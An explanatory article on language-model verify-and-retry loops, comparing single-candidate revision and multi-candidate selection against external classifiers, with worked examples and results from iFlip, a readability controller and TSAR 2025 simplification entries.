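# Checking language model outputs with an external classifier and retrying: one candidate or several per round, and the cost in attempts

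## How a verify-and-retry loop works

In a verify-and-retry loop, a language model writes an output and a separate check accepts or rejects it. The model writes again after each rejection until an output passes or the loop reaches a preset limit. Engineers build these loops because language models follow instructions only approximately, and because they sample text randomly, one word fragment at a time, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a poor one on the next.

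*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) describes the general process, in which a generator proposes outputs, a verifier scores them, and the search stops once one looks acceptable. The verifier's score is a proxy for whether an output is actually acceptable, which the loop never observes while it runs.

### The parts

The *generator* is the language model. It takes a task and returns a *candidate*, meaning one complete output.

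A *verifier* is any check that accepts or rejects candidates, such as unit tests for code, a rule checker, or a language model prompted to act as a judge. An *external classifier* is a verifier separate from the generator that assigns a label or score to the text. It is usually a small model trained on labelled examples. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) distinguishes these discriminative verifiers from generative ones, which judge an output by writing out their reasons. The survey *Trust but Verify!* (2025) rates trained and rule-based verifiers as more robust and better calibrated than a language model that is only prompted to judge.

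The *acceptance rule* turns the classifier's output into a yes or a no. The simplest rule accepts a text if the classifier gives it the wanted label. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model edits film reviews until a classifier built on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, gives them the opposite sentiment label. A threshold rule requires a minimum score, such as a probability of at least 0.9 for the wanted label, and an operator can tighten it without retraining anything. Some systems require a score within a band. The system in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) accepts a reading passage when the mean of four readability formulas falls between two school grades. Rules can also be combined. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a system for medical answers to patients, releases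 an answer only if its clinical-risk score and its hallucination-risk score (the risk of invented facts) are both 2 or lower.

*Feedback* is the information the generator receives after a rejection. It may receive nothing, or only the verdict. Wang and colleagues tried more detailed kinds: the classifier's probability, the words that most influenced its decision, and a written comment. The generator wrote those comments itself, so a loop can use an external classifier for the verdict and still rely on the generator for feedback.

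The *budget* is the largest number of attempts or rounds the loop may use. What the loop does when the budget runs out determines whether a rejected output can reach a user. The formal retry loop in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) stops with a failure and returns nothing. Rykhtik (2026), in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, keeps the last candidate even if the check rejected it. CareGuardAI replaces the answer with a refusal, such as advice to see a professional.

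Put together, with `R` rounds and `n` candidates per round:

```
history = empty
repeat up to R times:
    candidates = n outputs of generator(task, history)
    score every candidate with the classifier
    best = the candidate with the highest score
    if best meets the acceptance rule: return best
    if retries are revisions: add best and its feedback to history
return the fallback (a failure, a refusal or the last candidate)
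```

A *round* is one pass through the loop body, and an *attempt* is generating one candidate. When `n` = 1, each round is one attempt. With `n` candidates per round, a budget of `R` rounds allows up to `R` × `n` attempts.

Two probabilities describe a single candidate. The *pass rate*, s, is the probability that the classifier accepts it, and the *solve rate*, p, is the probability that it is correct. These would be equal with a perfect classifier, but real classifiers accept some wrong candidates and reject some correct ones. The *true accept rate* and *false accept rate* are the shares of correct and wrong candidates, respectively, that the classifier accepts. The *precision of acceptance* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. In *iFlip*, s and p are equal by definition because the goal is to change the classifier's prediction. They would differ if the same loop and classifier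 were used to produce reviews that human readers would find positive.

### One review, two strategies

In a hypothetical example, an editor wants a language model to turn this lukewarm film review into a positive one: "The story drags for two hours and the lead looks bored, though the camera work is lovely." A sentiment classifier returns the probability that a text is positive. The loop accepts any rewrite that scores above 0.5 and runs for at most five rounds.

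Under the *single-candidate strategy*, each round produces one draft, and the loop starts another round only if it rejects that draft. The first draft reads, "The story takes its time over two hours and the lead seems distant, though the camera work is lovely." The classifier returns 0.31, so the label is negative and the loop rejects the draft. The prompt for the second round contains the original review, the rejected draft, and feedback that the label was negative at 0.31 and that "seems distant" lowered the score the most. The model writes, "The story unfolds patiently over two hours, the lead is quietly magnetic, and the camera work is lovely." The classifier returns 0.96 and the loop exits. It used two rounds, two attempts and two classifier calls, and the remaining three rounds don't run.

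Under the *multi-candidate strategy* with four drafts per round, the model answers the first prompt four times. The classifier scores the drafts 0.31, 0.72, 0.18 and 0.94. Two pass, and the loop returns the 0.94 draft. This takes one round, four attempts and four classifier calls, which is twice as many drafts as before but half as many rounds. The editor may well wait less, since the model can write all four drafts at once. If the best draft had scored only 0.44, the loop would have gone into a second round, with either four new drafts or four revisions of the 0.44 draft.

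The early exit saves money, and Wang and colleagues found that without it, later edits can change the label of a review that already had the right one. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), whose loop writes programs, likewise instructs the model to use leftover attempts only to fix failures, never to polish something that has passed.

The sentiment classifier in the example also doesn't check whether the rewrite keeps the meaning of the original review. The original reviewer thought the lead looked bored, but the accepted draft calls the lead magnetic. The classifier would even accept a positive review of a different film. Zhou and colleagues guard against this kind of drift with a second check, which measures how many of the source's names, numbers and keywords survive an edit. They acknowledge that this check would still allow "increased by 20 percent" to become "decreased by 20 percent".

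### How many candidates, and what the model sees

The example varied the number of candidates per round. A loop can separately vary what the generator sees when it retries. *Resampling* generates again from the original prompt alone, while *revision* adds the rejected output, and usually feedback on it, to the prompt. Rykhtik compares the two, under the names redraw and repair, with one candidate at a time and executable tests as the verifier.

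Whether a loop resamples or revises is separate from how many candidates it produces per round, but the two choices get mixed up because the common names combine them. *Generative AI Act II* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) defines best-of-N as drawing N independent responses and returning the one with the highest score, and multi-turn correction as a chain in which each new response follows feedback on the earlier ones. A loop can also redraw one candidate at a time or revise several per round. SEIDR, a program-writing system that Rykhtik describes among earlier designs, revises in batches. It ranks its candidate programs and repairs or replaces them over several rounds, with up to 1,000 candidates in one of its experiments. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), a framework for producing synthetic data, is a fair example of batches without revision, since it generates more records than needed and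 keeps those that pass.

| | Resampling | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate per round | Draw again from the original prompt until one passes (Rykhtik's redraw) | Show the rejected text with feedback and ask for a new version (Wang and colleagues) |
| Several candidates per round | Draw a batch and keep what passes; if nothing does, draw a new batch (*NeMo Data Designer*) | Draw a batch, rank it, and ask for several revisions of the best rejects (SEIDR) |

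In the first round the two columns are the same, since there is nothing yet to revise. They part only after a rejection.

Resampling needs randomness. At temperature zero, the setting that removes random choice from sampling, a model gives the same reply to the same input, so asking again without changing the prompt is useless, as Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) point out in *Hybrid AI Patterns*. Revision needs outside information to differ in practice from resampling. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that when a model revises its own answer to an objective question without such information, the result behaves like a fresh generation.

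### Why the check sits outside the generator

The best-known early loop, *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), had no outside check. The same language model wrote a draft, wrote feedback on it, and used the feedback to rewrite it, for at most four iterations. Across seven tasks, the outputs improved by about 20 percentage points on average over a single generation. On one of these tasks, sentiment reversal, which is similar to the film review above, GPT-4's preference score rose from 3.8 to 36.2.

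Mathematics was the exception, with scores changing by 0.2 points or less. On 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. With the same method, the gain rose above 5 points when an outside source flagged the wrong answers, which suggests that the weak step was judging what needed fixing. *ATLAS* (2026) reports the same problem. When its version of Self-Refine could stop on the model's own approval, it stopped after a single feedback call on most questions.

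Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues critically reviewed the self-correction literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself in general tasks using only feedback it had been prompted to produce. Self-correction did work where reliable external feedback was available, such as the results of running code, and where developers had trained models for it on large datasets. They also showed that some of the loops behind earlier successes used the correct answer, which a deployed system would not have, to decide whether to continue. Others started from needlessly poor first drafts. In some tasks, Self-Refine's initial prompt included examples that did not match the task, so part of its gain may be recovery from a poor start.

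The negative finding in that survey is out of date. It would now be too strong to say that models cannot correct themselves, because researchers have since used reinforcement learning to train them to do so. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) cites SCoRe and S²R as examples. The survey's finding about external feedback still holds, but *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that improvement under outside feedback is not evidence that a model can find its own mistakes.

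A second argument for an external check is that a model may be biased towards its own outputs. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), model judges give higher scores to text they recognise as their own, and the effect follows how predictable the text is to the judge, which is close to what the generator's training optimised. The evidence is mixed, though. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a judge of tool-using agents and found that its average bias towards its own outputs, +0.012, was within the range for four other generators. On one metric, the order of tool calls, it over-credited itself by 0.172, compared with at most 0.008 for any other generator. Self-preference looks like a hazard to test for, but a weaker reason for an external check than the lack of new information in a self-check.

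Zhou and colleagues add a practical reason to use fixed code instead of a prompted judge, which can accept a text on one run and reject it on the next. Fixed code gives the same verdict every time, so an engineer can later work out why the system released an output.

### What people use the loop for

To control style or reading level, Zhou and colleagues used a loop that produced text in the requested difficulty band in 92.5 to 98.8 percent of runs, compared with 21.1 to 31.6 percent for single prompts, although they measured success with the same formula that guided the loop. To filter unsafe text, *CARE* (2025) uses a safety classifier to check the output as the model writes it. When the output turns unsafe, the system deletes the last stretch and the model continues from there. In code repair, the verifier is a compiler or a test suite, and its error messages go back to the model, as *The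 Art of Repair* (2025) describes. For training data, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CasualSynth*, retry each failed record with a note on what was wrong, because models fail most on unusual cases and discarding the failures would remove rare events from the dataset.

### What papers count as an attempt

Budgets are hard to compare because papers count attempts differently. *Where Autonomy Belongs* uses "attempt" much as defined above, to mean writing, saving and verifying the program once. *A-ProS* (2026) allows four attempts, a first try and three refinements. Wang and colleagues allow K refinements after the first draft, which makes K + 1 candidates. Cheng and colleagues also call their limit K, the "maximum refinements", but their pseudocode counts the first draft as one of the K. With K = 5, Wang and colleagues' loop can write six candidates, while Cheng and colleagues' can write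 only five.

Other differences are much larger. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026), an attempt is an entire run of a pipeline with its own inner verification loop, and eight attempts at one case study took 150 model calls. The same number of attempts can also use different numbers of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) warns that its budgets count proof attempts and do not equalise tokens.

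"Pass" has a similar problem. Xia and colleagues define Pass@N as the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct, whether or not it is selected. The average of Pass@N over a set of tasks is called *coverage*. The pass rate s is the probability that the classifier accepts a single candidate. A loop can have high coverage and still return an incorrect candidate.

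## Retrying with one candidate at a time

When a loop works on one candidate at a time, the main thing it can change after a rejection is the next prompt. It can resample with the same prompt and rely on chance, or revise by rewriting the prompt.

### Resampling

After a rejection, a resampling loop discards the candidate and the classifier's verdict and sends the same prompt again, so the fifth attempt at a task has the same chance of passing as the first.

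Retrying with one candidate at a time works when misses fall on both sides of the target, but works badly when they all fall on the same side. The single-shot baseline of Zhou and colleagues redrew any passage whose length fell outside 90 to 120 percent of the target and kept the one closest to the target length. This took about two attempts per passage and brought lengths to within 7 to 12 percent of the target on average. The redraws did not improve the reading level. All three models wrote passages 1.7 to 3.2 school grades too easy at the two lowest levels and 5.5 to 11.6 grades too hard at the three highest. Redrawing for reading level would have sampled from the same skewed distribution, so most draws would have missed on the same side.

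Resampling relies on randomness in how the model picks each token, and the temperature setting controls the amount of randomness. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score. The software divides the scores by the temperature T and converts them into probabilities, so that a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If the best token scores one point higher than the runner-up, it is about 3 times as likely to be picked at T = 0.9 and about 22,000 times as likely at T = 0.1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token instead, which is called greedy decoding.

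Under greedy decoding, the prompt and the tokens so far determine the next token, so the same prompt produces the same text. A retry at temperature zero therefore repeats the rejected output, and the classifier rejects it again.

Real servers are a little less repeatable than this. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the variation to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added affects the last digits of the sum, and fast serving software picks that order according to how many requests it is processing together. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it may differ. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the code that computes attention, one of the model's core operations, and got different text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. A retry loop still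 shouldn't rely on this variation, because it depends on server load and software versions, which the loop doesn't control.

### Revision

Revision avoids the problem by changing the prompt. Wang and colleagues write the step as

x̃ₖ = G(x, x̃ₖ₋₁, y, ỹ, fₖ)

where G is the generator, x the original text, x̃ₖ₋₁ the draft that just failed, y the original label, ỹ the wanted label and fₖ the feedback. Only the latest draft goes back in. Older drafts drop out of the prompt, so nothing in it would warn the model that it was returning to a version that had already failed.

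Two entries to a 2025 text simplification competition used this procedure with a trained classifier. The task was to rewrite English passages for learners at a set level of the CEFR, the European scale of language ability that runs from A1 to C2. In *HIT-YOU at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, Shimada, Bian and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write a first version and ran the competition's CEFR classifier on it. If the predicted level didn't match the target, the next prompt included the original document, the failed version and a short message giving both levels and whether to raise or lower the difficulty. The prompt asked for a new simplification of the original. They allowed up to five such rounds.

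Of 200 texts, 129 passed on the first draft. One revision fixed 31 of the remaining 71, a second fixed 14 of 40, a third 7 of 26 and a fourth 2 of 19. The other 17 never passed. The success rate per round fell from 44 percent to 11 percent, partly because the easier texts had already passed. Shimada and colleagues did not run a resampling control, so some of the 54 texts fixed by revision might also have passed if the model had simply generated a new draft.

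Revision lowered the revised texts' score from 0.85 to 0.79 on an automatic measure of how well a text keeps its source's meaning. Some of the apparent progress may also come from formatting. Revision changed how many line breaks GPT-5 used, and when Shimada and colleagues removed the line breaks from another of their systems' outputs, that system's error against the same classifier roughly doubled.

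Roșcan and Nisioi (2025), in *Archaeology at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, ran a similar loop at temperature 0.1, where plain resampling would have returned nearly the same text each time. They gave the model one line of feedback, telling it to simplify more aggressively or to add complexity. With up to five attempts, Llama 3.1 8B's level error fell from 0.561 to 0.255 CEFR levels, while its output's similarity to the source fell only from 0.794 to 0.781.

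The same loop had two problems with Llama 3.2 1B, a model with one billion parameters. The model sometimes answered repeated corrections by cutting a whole paragraph to one or two sentences. It also added notes about its own edits, and the classifier graded the notes along with the text. Wang and colleagues deal with the second problem by having the model wrap its edit in tags, so the loop can separate it from any notes.

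The competition scored these entries with the same classifier that guided the loops. *Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025) reports that this classifier combines three fine-tuned models and was off by 0.34 of a level on its test set. Simplifications by experienced English teachers missed their intended level by 0.6 when scored by the same classifier. Both loops came closer than the teachers did, which suggests that their low error reflects agreement with the classifier rather than better judgement of what learners can read.

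### What the classifier can tell the generator

A *bare rejection* is the least feedback a loop can give the model. It indicates that the draft failed but not why. This may be enough when there are only two possible labels, since a draft can then be wrong in only one way.

A *confidence score* also shows how far off the draft was. A review that the classifier labels negative with a score of 0.52 probably needs a small change, and one it labels negative at 0.99 probably needs a rewrite. The score requires no extra computation, because the classifier produces it anyway.

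If the labels have an order, as reading levels do, the classifier can also show which direction to revise in. Both simplification loops used this. Topics have no order, so knowing that an article reads as sport and not business gives no direction beyond the name of the target topic.

*Feature attribution* identifies the words that contributed most to the label. Wang and colleagues tried four established methods. LIME and SHAP alter or hide words and measure how the prediction changes. Gradient × Input and AttnLRP instead trace the prediction back through the network, so they need access to the classifier's internals. The prompt then listed the top tenth of the words or the top ten words, whichever was more.

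The last option is a *verbal critique*, in which a language model reads the failed draft and suggests specific changes, which a score can't do. However, a critique requires another generation in every round. With the smallest model Wang and colleagues used, a full run over the news dataset took 17.9 hours with critiques and 7.3 hours with confidence scores.

A more specific error message can make repair much more likely to succeed. Handschuh and colleagues had a model repair rules written in a formal language, with a rule checker as the verifier. Their repair prompt contained the policy, the permitted vocabulary, the failed rule and the checker's message. When the message named only the expected symbol, the first repair succeeded in 5 of 10 runs. When it named the fix, all 10 succeeded. In a larger set of drafts for 12 policies, naming the fix raised repairs within two attempts from 8 of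 15 to 14 of 15. A sentiment or topic classifier can't identify an exact error as a syntax checker does, so it can only provide hints about its own decision.

### Editing until the label flips: iFlip

*iFlip*, the system behind the film-review example, is the fullest test of these kinds of feedback with a trained classifier. It produces *counterfactuals*, which are versions of a text edited as little as possible so that the classifier changes its prediction. Researchers use counterfactuals to explain classifiers and to produce training data.

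Wang and colleagues used three datasets. IMDb holds film reviews labelled positive or negative, and AG News holds articles in four topics. SNLI holds pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The loop edited the premise in one set of runs and the hypothesis in another. The generators were OLMo2-7B, Qwen3-32B and LLaMA3.3-70B, where the number before the "B" is the size in billions of parameters. Each ran at temperature 0.9 and could revise its first draft up to five times. A BERT classifier, trained separately for each dataset, checked the drafts.

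The single-pass baselines were FIZLE, which asks a model for a minimal edit that flips the label, and CGG, which also gives the model examples and the most influential quarter of the words. The table shows the percentage of texts whose label changed. *iFlip* used critiques as feedback in these results.

| Dataset | Generator | FIZLE | CGG | iFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | OLMo2-7B | 58.5 | 88.5 | 98.4 |
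| | Qwen3-32B | 68.4 | 86.3 | 98.0 |
| | LLaMA3.3-70B | 92.4 | 88.7 | 99.6 |
| AG News | OLMo2-7B | 30.8 | 51.0 | 73.5 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 16.4 | 36.4 | 73.2 |
| | LLaMA3.3-70B | 41.6 | 52.6 | 90.0 |
| SNLI, premise | OLMo2-7B | 30.5 | 16.9 | 63.8 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 45.4 | 20.0 | 59.6 |
| | LLaMA3.3-70B | 40.2 | 30.7 | 56.6 |
| SNLI, hypothesis | OLMo2-7B | 40.4 | 25.3 | 77.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 52.4 | 28.3 | 75.4 |
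| | LLaMA3.3-70B | 53.4 | 27.1 | 68.0 |

Averaged across all kinds of feedback, *iFlip*'s flip rate was about double that of the single-pass methods and 53 percent higher than that of Causal What-Ifs, which revises repeatedly but uses no outside feedback and does not stop when it succeeds. Its edits were somewhat larger, with similarity to the original about 5 percent lower than for the three baselines. In a small user study, three people rated ten edited news articles and gave *iFlip* 5.1 out of 6 for overall satisfaction, compared with 2.7 and 2.9 for the single-pass methods.

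Some of this advantage does not come from retrying. On IMDb, the loop needed only 0.13 revisions per review with OLMo2-7B, so more than four in five first drafts must have passed. FIZLE, with the same model, flipped 58.5 percent. Most of that gap comes from the opening prompt, so the IMDb results are weak evidence for the value of a loop.

The flip rate is also looser than the loop's acceptance rule, because it counts any change of label, while the loop accepts only the target label. In one SNLI example, the target was "contradiction" but the draft ended up as "entailment" (the premise implies the hypothesis), which counts as a flip even though the loop failed. The news and SNLI figures may therefore overstate how often the loop reached its target. This problem can't arise with only two labels.

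#### Gains by round

Wang and colleagues define *flip@k* as the share of texts with at least one successful flip within k iterations. With OLMo2-7B, it kept rising up to k = 15, but most of the gain came in the early iterations. On SNLI premises, fewer than 30 percent of texts flipped in the first iteration, and 56 to 66 percent, depending on the feedback, flipped within the usual limit of five revisions.

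Harder tasks needed more revisions. The average was at most 0.13 for film reviews, 0.8 to 1.5 for news and 1.8 to 3.2 for SNLI. Similarity to the original also fell with more revisions, and it fell faster after the fourth. Wang and colleagues suggest stopping at three or four where staying close to the source matters.

#### Does the feedback do the work?

To find out, they reran the loop with OLMo2-7B, first without feedback and then with feedback that named random words as the important ones. Gradient × Input represents the four attribution methods here because it did best on average.

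| Feedback | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 74.2 | 50.8 | 77.8 | 74.8 |
| Random words | 97.0 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Gradient × Input | 97.6 | 77.3 | 62.4 | 78.2 | 78.9 |
| Confidence | 96.4 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 82.6 | 80.9 |
| Verbal critique | 98.4 | 73.5 | 63.8 | 77.0 | 78.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback generally helps, but the table supports this only weakly. With this model, the single-pass methods average 40 and 45 percent, the loop without feedback reaches 75, and feedback adds at most six points more. Random words did better on average than the critiques or any of the real attributions, so for this model, pointing to some words apparently mattered more than pointing to the right ones.

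This result may not generalise far. OLMo2-7B was the smallest of the three generators, and a larger one may benefit more from good feedback. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to write shorter critiques, its flip rate on SNLI hypotheses dropped from 75.4 to 42.2 percent, but its rate on film reviews didn't change. On news, Qwen3-32B reached 97.5 percent with confidence, influential words and critique combined, but no more than 75 percent with any single kind of feedback.

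In the published prompt templates for confidence and attribution feedback, the model is told that its draft already has the wanted label and is asked to make the edit smaller. Those instructions fit a run that continues after a success, but the loop revises only after a failure. If the experiments used these templates on failed drafts, the model was wrongly told that the drafts had succeeded, and the comparison would understate what these kinds of feedback can do.

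#### Stopping at the first success

Stopping at the first draft that passed affected the flip rate more than the feedback did. When Wang and colleagues had OLMo2-7B use all its revisions even after a draft had passed, the flip rate with confidence feedback fell from 96.4 to 67.7 percent on film reviews and from 66.0 to 34.0 percent on SNLI premises. The smallest drop was 0.4 points, for critiques on film reviews. On news and SNLI, the flip rate fell by at least 13 points with every kind of feedback.

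One example shows how retrying can replace a good draft with a worse one. The original hypothesis was about a man making designs in the dirt outside, and the target label was contradiction. The second draft had a man cleaning a spotless carpet indoors, and it passed. The third kept the carpet but added the man in the dirt back in, and the label returned to neutral. Two further revisions made the sentence longer without recovering the contradiction.

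In another example, the premise described a businessman silently meditating in front of a camera, and the hypothesis described him giving a heated interview. Over five rounds the classifier returned neutral, contradiction, neutral, contradiction, neutral. Wang and colleagues attributed this oscillation to instability near the *decision boundary*, where the two labels are about equally likely and a trivial edit can change the result.

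But the five drafts printed in the paper match the original word for word. A fixed classifier should give the same text the same label, so something too small to show in print, perhaps spacing or punctuation, must have changed between rounds. A loop that stops at the first success would have ended in round two and reported a flip for a sentence whose wording hadn't changed. Stopping early protects a good draft from later edits, but it can just as easily keep one that passed by luck. A threshold rule would make this less likely.

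### Editing a text into a band: the readability controller

Zhou and colleagues use a fixed formula instead of a trained classifier, which makes it easier to see what each revision does. Their controller checks whether a passage's school grade g, the mean of four formulas, falls within one of five bands, which are 6 to 8 for Level 1, 8 to 10 for Level 2, 10 to 12 for Level 3, 12 to 14 for Level 4, and 14 to 20 for Level 5. It stops after at most five rounds of editing.

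It never asks for a new passage. The model may only replace words, change the structure of sentences, or do both, and the controller chooses which according to what is off. After each edit the controller measures the distance from the middle of the band,

D = |g − c| / h

where c is the band's centre and h is half its width. The edited version replaces the current one only if it lands in the band or brings D down. It must also pass the content check, which Zhou and colleagues call a *fidelity gate*. With Rₑ, Rₙ and Rₖ for the shares of the source's names, numbers and keywords that survive,

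fidelity = 0.45 Rₑ + 0.35 Rₙ + 0.20 Rₖ

and an edit needs at least 0.72, or 0.85 for some local edits.

A hypothetical passage at grade 12.4 has Level 2 as its target, so c = 9, h = 1 and D = 3.4. The model first uses simpler words, which lowers the grade to 11.1 and D to 2.1, so the controller keeps the edit. Next the model breaks up the long sentences and reaches 9.5, which is inside the band, but it drops two of five names, two of four numbers and three of ten keywords. Fidelity is 0.27 + 0.175 + 0.14 = 0.585, so the controller rejects the edit and tries another from the version at 11.1. Unlike *iFlip*, which always revises the latest draft, this loop can't get worse on its own measure from one round to the next.

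| Model | Single-shot hits (%) | Loop hits (%) | Average edit rounds | Tokens per accepted passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 31.6 | 92.5 | 1.78 | 19,605 |
| grok-4.1-fast | 21.1 | 98.8 | 1.74 | 15,949 |
| gemini-3-flash | 31.6 | not run | not run | not run |
| deepseek-v3.2 | not run | 95.0 | 1.68 | 8,754 |

The single-shot figures come from 38 passages per model and the loop figures from 80. A 600-word passage is about 800 tokens long, and every model used more than ten times that many tokens per accepted passage.

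The jump from about 30 to over 90 percent overstates what the loop adds, because the single-shot runs wrote a passage from a topic, while the loop adapted an existing passage from an archive of earlier outputs. A fair test would give both the same starting text. The loop was also scored with the same formula that guided it, so Zhou and colleagues call the result close to tautological as a claim about how hard the text is to read. The experiment does show that code can steer a model into a numerical range in about two rounds, even when the model's own estimate of the range is badly off.

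The argument for small edits is that each round keeps what the previous one got right, while a full rewrite discards it and puts every fact in the passage at risk again. Accepted passages averaged 0.92 to 0.93 on fidelity, well above the gate, so the controller wasn't succeeding by deleting difficult names and numbers. Zhou and colleagues credit the restriction to small edits for this fidelity, but they never ran the same loop with full rewrites. The closest comparison is Shimada and colleagues' GPT-5 loop, which generated a new simplification every round and lost meaning along the way. That result fits the argument, but the tasks and the measures of meaning differ too much to settle it.

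Small edits also limit how far a passage's reading level can move. At Levels 2 to 4, the finished passages averaged within about a quarter of a grade of the band's centre. At Level 1 they stayed 0.66 to 1.02 grades above the centre, in a band that extends only one grade either side. At Level 5 they were 1.61 to 2.12 grades above the centre, but still inside that level's wider band. For Level 5, Zhou and colleagues suspect either the cautious editing or the formulas, which react sharply to dense vocabulary and long clauses at the top of the scale, but their data aren't enough to tell which. Stopping at the first hit may also contribute, since a passage that is being made easier stops just inside the upper edge of its band.

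## Drawing several candidates per round

A loop that draws several candidates per round can choose among them before it changes the prompt. If any of the n candidates passes, the loop returns one that passed and stops. If none passes, it can revise the best reject, revise several, or discard the batch and draw n new candidates.

Suppose four drafts of the film review score 0.44, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.12, and the threshold is 0.5. One option is to request four revisions of the 0.44 draft, which is closest to passing. But if that draft has a fault that small edits can't remove, all four revisions may inherit it. Requesting two revisions each of the 0.44 and 0.38 drafts spreads that risk. Drawing four new drafts avoids it, but loses whatever the first batch got right.

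Best-of-N sampling is this loop with a budget of one round, so N = n. It usually has no acceptance rule and returns the highest-scoring candidate, however low its score. An engineer who wants to keep bad outputs from users has to add a threshold and a fallback.

### Which candidate to return

When several candidates pass, the loop can return the first one accepted, a random one, or the one with the highest score.

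The first two rules are equally good if the candidates are independent draws from the same prompt. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this by giving each candidate a random arrival time, so that picking at random among the accepted candidates is the same as picking the earliest. Under either rule, the chance of returning a correct candidate is the chance that at least one passes, 1 − (1 − s)^N, times the chance that an accepted candidate is correct, so scoring more candidates after one has passed can't improve the result. This doesn't hold for revisions, because each one depends on the drafts before it.

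Taking the first accepted candidate works badly with a weak check. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) tested this method on a system that translates questions into database queries. The system drew three queries at temperature 0.7 and returned the first one whose result wasn't empty. GPT-4o's score for overlap with the reference was 0.467, compared with 0.527 for a single query at temperature zero. The first query passed for 79 to 91 percent of questions, so the system usually returned what a single draw at temperature 0.7 would have produced. The experiment changed the temperature and the selection rule together, so it can't separate their effects.

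Choosing the highest score, or *argmax selection*, uses more of what the classifier provides. Iyengar gives the probability that the chosen candidate is correct as

P_N = N p E[H(Y)^(N−1)]

Here p is the solve rate, Y is the score of a correct candidate, and H(y) is the share of all candidates, correct and wrong, that score y or less. E is the average over the possible values of Y. The formula requires scores to be *atomless*, meaning that no single score has a positive probability, so ties don't occur.

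This follows from considering a single candidate, which is correct with probability p. If its score is Y, each of the other N − 1 candidates scores lower with probability H(Y), so all of them do with probability H(Y)^(N−1). Averaging this over Y and multiplying by p gives the chance that this candidate is both correct and the winner. Any of the N candidates could win, but only one can, so the chance that the winner is correct is N times as large.

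In a hypothetical example, one candidate in five is correct. Wrong candidates' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while correct candidates' scores have density 2y and so tend to be higher. The share of all candidates scoring below y is then H(y) = 0.8y + 0.2y². The chance that the top-scoring candidate is correct, P_N, is 20 percent with one candidate, 25 percent with two and 29 percent with four. It approaches only 33 percent as the number of candidates grows, even though a very large batch almost certainly contains a correct one.

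It stops there because the winner of a large batch nearly always comes from the top of the score range, so how well the classifier separates good from bad candidates in the middle no longer matters. In this example, a correct candidate is twice as likely as a wrong one to score near 1, but wrong candidates are four times as common overall, so one winner in three is correct. If fewer than one in five candidates at the top had been correct, a large enough batch would have done worse than a single draw.

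By comparison, accepting any candidate above 0.5 gives a precision of 27 percent in the same example. Argmax selection does better because precision keeps rising as scores increase above the threshold, though this may not hold for a real classifier. If the classifier returns only "pass" or "fail", all accepted candidates tie, so argmax selection is the same as choosing among them at random.

In Iyengar's measurements, choosing the highest-scoring candidate beat accept-or-reject rules on two benchmarks but not on a third. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, a language model estimated the probability that each patch was right. With two or more patches per issue, choosing the highest estimate beat every acceptance threshold tested. On the maths problems of MATH-500, choosing the highest score from Weaver, which combines many weaker scorers, gave 86 to 93 percent correct answers,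 against about 81 percent for model judges that only accept or reject. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, choosing by Weaver score gave about 43 percent correct answers, below the 46 to 49 percent from a single judge call. An engineer should therefore compare the two rules on labelled examples of the actual task.

### Making the candidates differ

Four copies of a draft use four attempts but give the classifier only one distinct text to check. Iyengar's formulas assume that candidates are independent given the task and don't account for near-duplicates, so they may overstate how much a large batch helps.

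Language models often repeat themselves when asked the same question again. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, at temperature 1.0. They compared the answers using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. For 79 percent of the pairs of model and question, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8.

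In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs with different ideas also exceed the 0.8 threshold, because they answer the same prompt. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river, and the rest included many rarer ideas. At that rate, a classifier that rejected river metaphors would reject all four answers in a batch about 42 percent of the time.

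One remedy is to discard near-duplicates and draw replacements. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) had a model list possible problems with ten research papers, keeping 512 candidates per paper. Independent draws found 80 of 178 known issues, and only 656 of the 5,120 candidates were distinct in meaning. Rejecting near-duplicates and giving the model a list of used ideas to avoid raised the number of known issues found to 140, but used about five times as many tokens. This task calls for many different answers, so a loop that needs only one passing text would gain less.

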